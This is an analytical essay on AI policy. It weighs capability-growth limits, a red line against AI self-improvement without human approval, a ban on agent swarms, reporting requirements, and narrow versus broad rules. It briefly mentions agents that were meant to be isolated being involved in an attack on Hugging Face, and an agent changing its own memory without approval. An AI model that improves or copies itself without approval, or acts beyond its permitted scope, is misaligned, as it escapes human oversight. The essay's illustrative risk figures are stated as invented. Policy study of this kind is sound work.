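A limit on growth addresses the worry that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to control them, whatever drives the growth. Supporters of such limits distinguish them from a pause. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In principle the limit would cover an intelligence explosion driven by software, chips or agent collectives, but it would not cover misuse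 of existing models or Christiano's scenario, in which people slowly lose their influence without any burst of progress.

Somebody has to measure the growth. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier trend, depending on how METR analysed the data. If the law had forbidden anything above 1.5 times, the regulator and the company could each have cited METR's estimates in its own favour. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month. Mowshowitz's "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. The extrapolation may well be wrong, but people who cite it in support of the draft need a law that takes effect sooner.

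Larsen and colleagues warn that limits of this kind can also create an *overhang*, a stock of better algorithms that researchers have found but the rules stop them from using. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company that abandoned a one-year freeze could become three times as efficient almost at once, so a rule meant to prevent sudden jumps might cause one. They reply that the delay is still worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments might lift the limits gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress too, which would reduce the overhang but make the rule cover the ideas companies' researchers pursue as well as the models they train.

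### A red line at self-improvement

A *red line* is a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Field and colleagues quote, sets one for a particular mechanism: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

The danger of recursive self-improvement is a loop that runs faster than people can follow. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He says fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

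The Beijing wording fits the autonomous sense of self-improvement well but the compounding sense badly. Even if an engineer approves every change, improvements can build on each other until nobody understands what they are approving. An agent that tidies its own memory notes without asking, however, has improved itself without approval and would break the rule.

Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 saw a difficulty with fixing this by making the red line more precise. The paper calls it the *specification problem*. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent.

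The rule "AI must not set off an explosion" names the danger but gives an inspector nothing to check. A rule based on Anthropic's early warning threshold, "Progress must not double with a substantial contribution from AI", is much easier to check. But in the growth model, a company can double its speed whether its loop is strengthening or fading. The rule would stop both kinds of company, although only those with a strengthening loop are heading for an explosion. It would also allow a company to continue if its loop was strengthening but its progress had so far sped up by only half. A more concrete rule, such as a limit on a coding benchmark score, would be even less closely tied to the danger, and companies could avoid it by training for a different benchmark.

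This is a serious objection to treating a red line as a definition of the danger. It is less serious for a line that only triggers an investigation, because a false alarm then causes some delay and paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could stop useful work for years.

The interviewees were divided on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance, much as Altman and colleagues had said about stopping superintelligence. Others worried that a line might be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to have any effect. A company researcher expected AI to pass some thresholds without much consequence, which would make them look "pretty silly" in hindsight. But a former company researcher described red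 lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Outsiders can apply crude rules without relying on a company's judgement about its own safety.

### A ban on large swarms

Davenport proposes outlawing large agent swarms on the premise that a person can supervise only a handful of agents, and cites the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the ban would have prevented that attack depends on the definition of a swarm. If a swarm means agents that a developer has set up to work together, the ban would not have applied, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. If it means any large number of agents running at once, the ban would have covered the attack, but it would also stop a company from running a thousand separate assistants for a thousand customers.

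Requiring developers to check that supposedly isolated agents really are isolated would more closely match what went wrong in July. It would be easy to justify but would do little about an agent that causes harm by itself.

### Reporting instead of prohibition

Almost all of the interviewees favoured measures based on transparency, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The most common suggestions were compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, more information for outsiders about the systems companies use internally, and meaningful human oversight. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some of these views.

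People can agree on reporting without agreeing on which route is dangerous, which is a large advantage in a dispute about scope. The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan has already produced some of this information. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and the latest scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders can use that fact whether they fear self-improvement, misuse or a gradual loss of control.

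Reports don't stop anything by themselves, though, and companies have reasons to withhold the most useful parts, as Anthropic did with METR's report. A reporting law would have to specify who can see the confidential material and what they may do if it alarms them, and the second rule would again require thresholds.

### How broad a rule should be

The main argument for broad limits is that they don't require anyone to predict the route to danger. A cap on overall capability would apply to a new paradigm that no legislator has heard of, whereas a red line at self-improvement would not. But the cap would also hold back harmless uses, including the medical and scientific work that Altman and Brockman give as reasons to keep building smarter AI.

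Narrow rules cost less and are easier to defend, because their supporters need to show only that one danger is real. But they fail if companies find a way around them or if the danger comes from a different mechanism.

In the earlier example of three routes with a shared precondition, the choice between a narrow rule and a broad one depends heavily on enforcement. The total risk was 11.1%, and a narrow rule that completely closed the likeliest route lowered it to 6.8%. To achieve the same reduction, a broad rule would have to make the precondition 39% less likely. If evasion meant that the narrow rule only halved the risk from that route, the total would be 8.9%, and a broad rule could match it by making the precondition about 20% less likely. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a poorly enforced broad rule can be worse than a strictly enforced narrow one.

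One compromise is to set a broad cap high enough to leave most AI alone. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that systems at around today's level should face minimal additional regulation, and treats superintelligence as a separate case. This reduces the burden on ordinary developers but leaves out dangers that don't require superintelligence. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News he saw no plausible path for a model to improve itself beyond human control. He thought it more plausible that someone would use AI's instructions to make and release a biological weapon. If Das is right, neither a high cap nor a red line at self-improvement addresses the more likely disaster, and governments would need a separate rule on weapons, covering models already in use.
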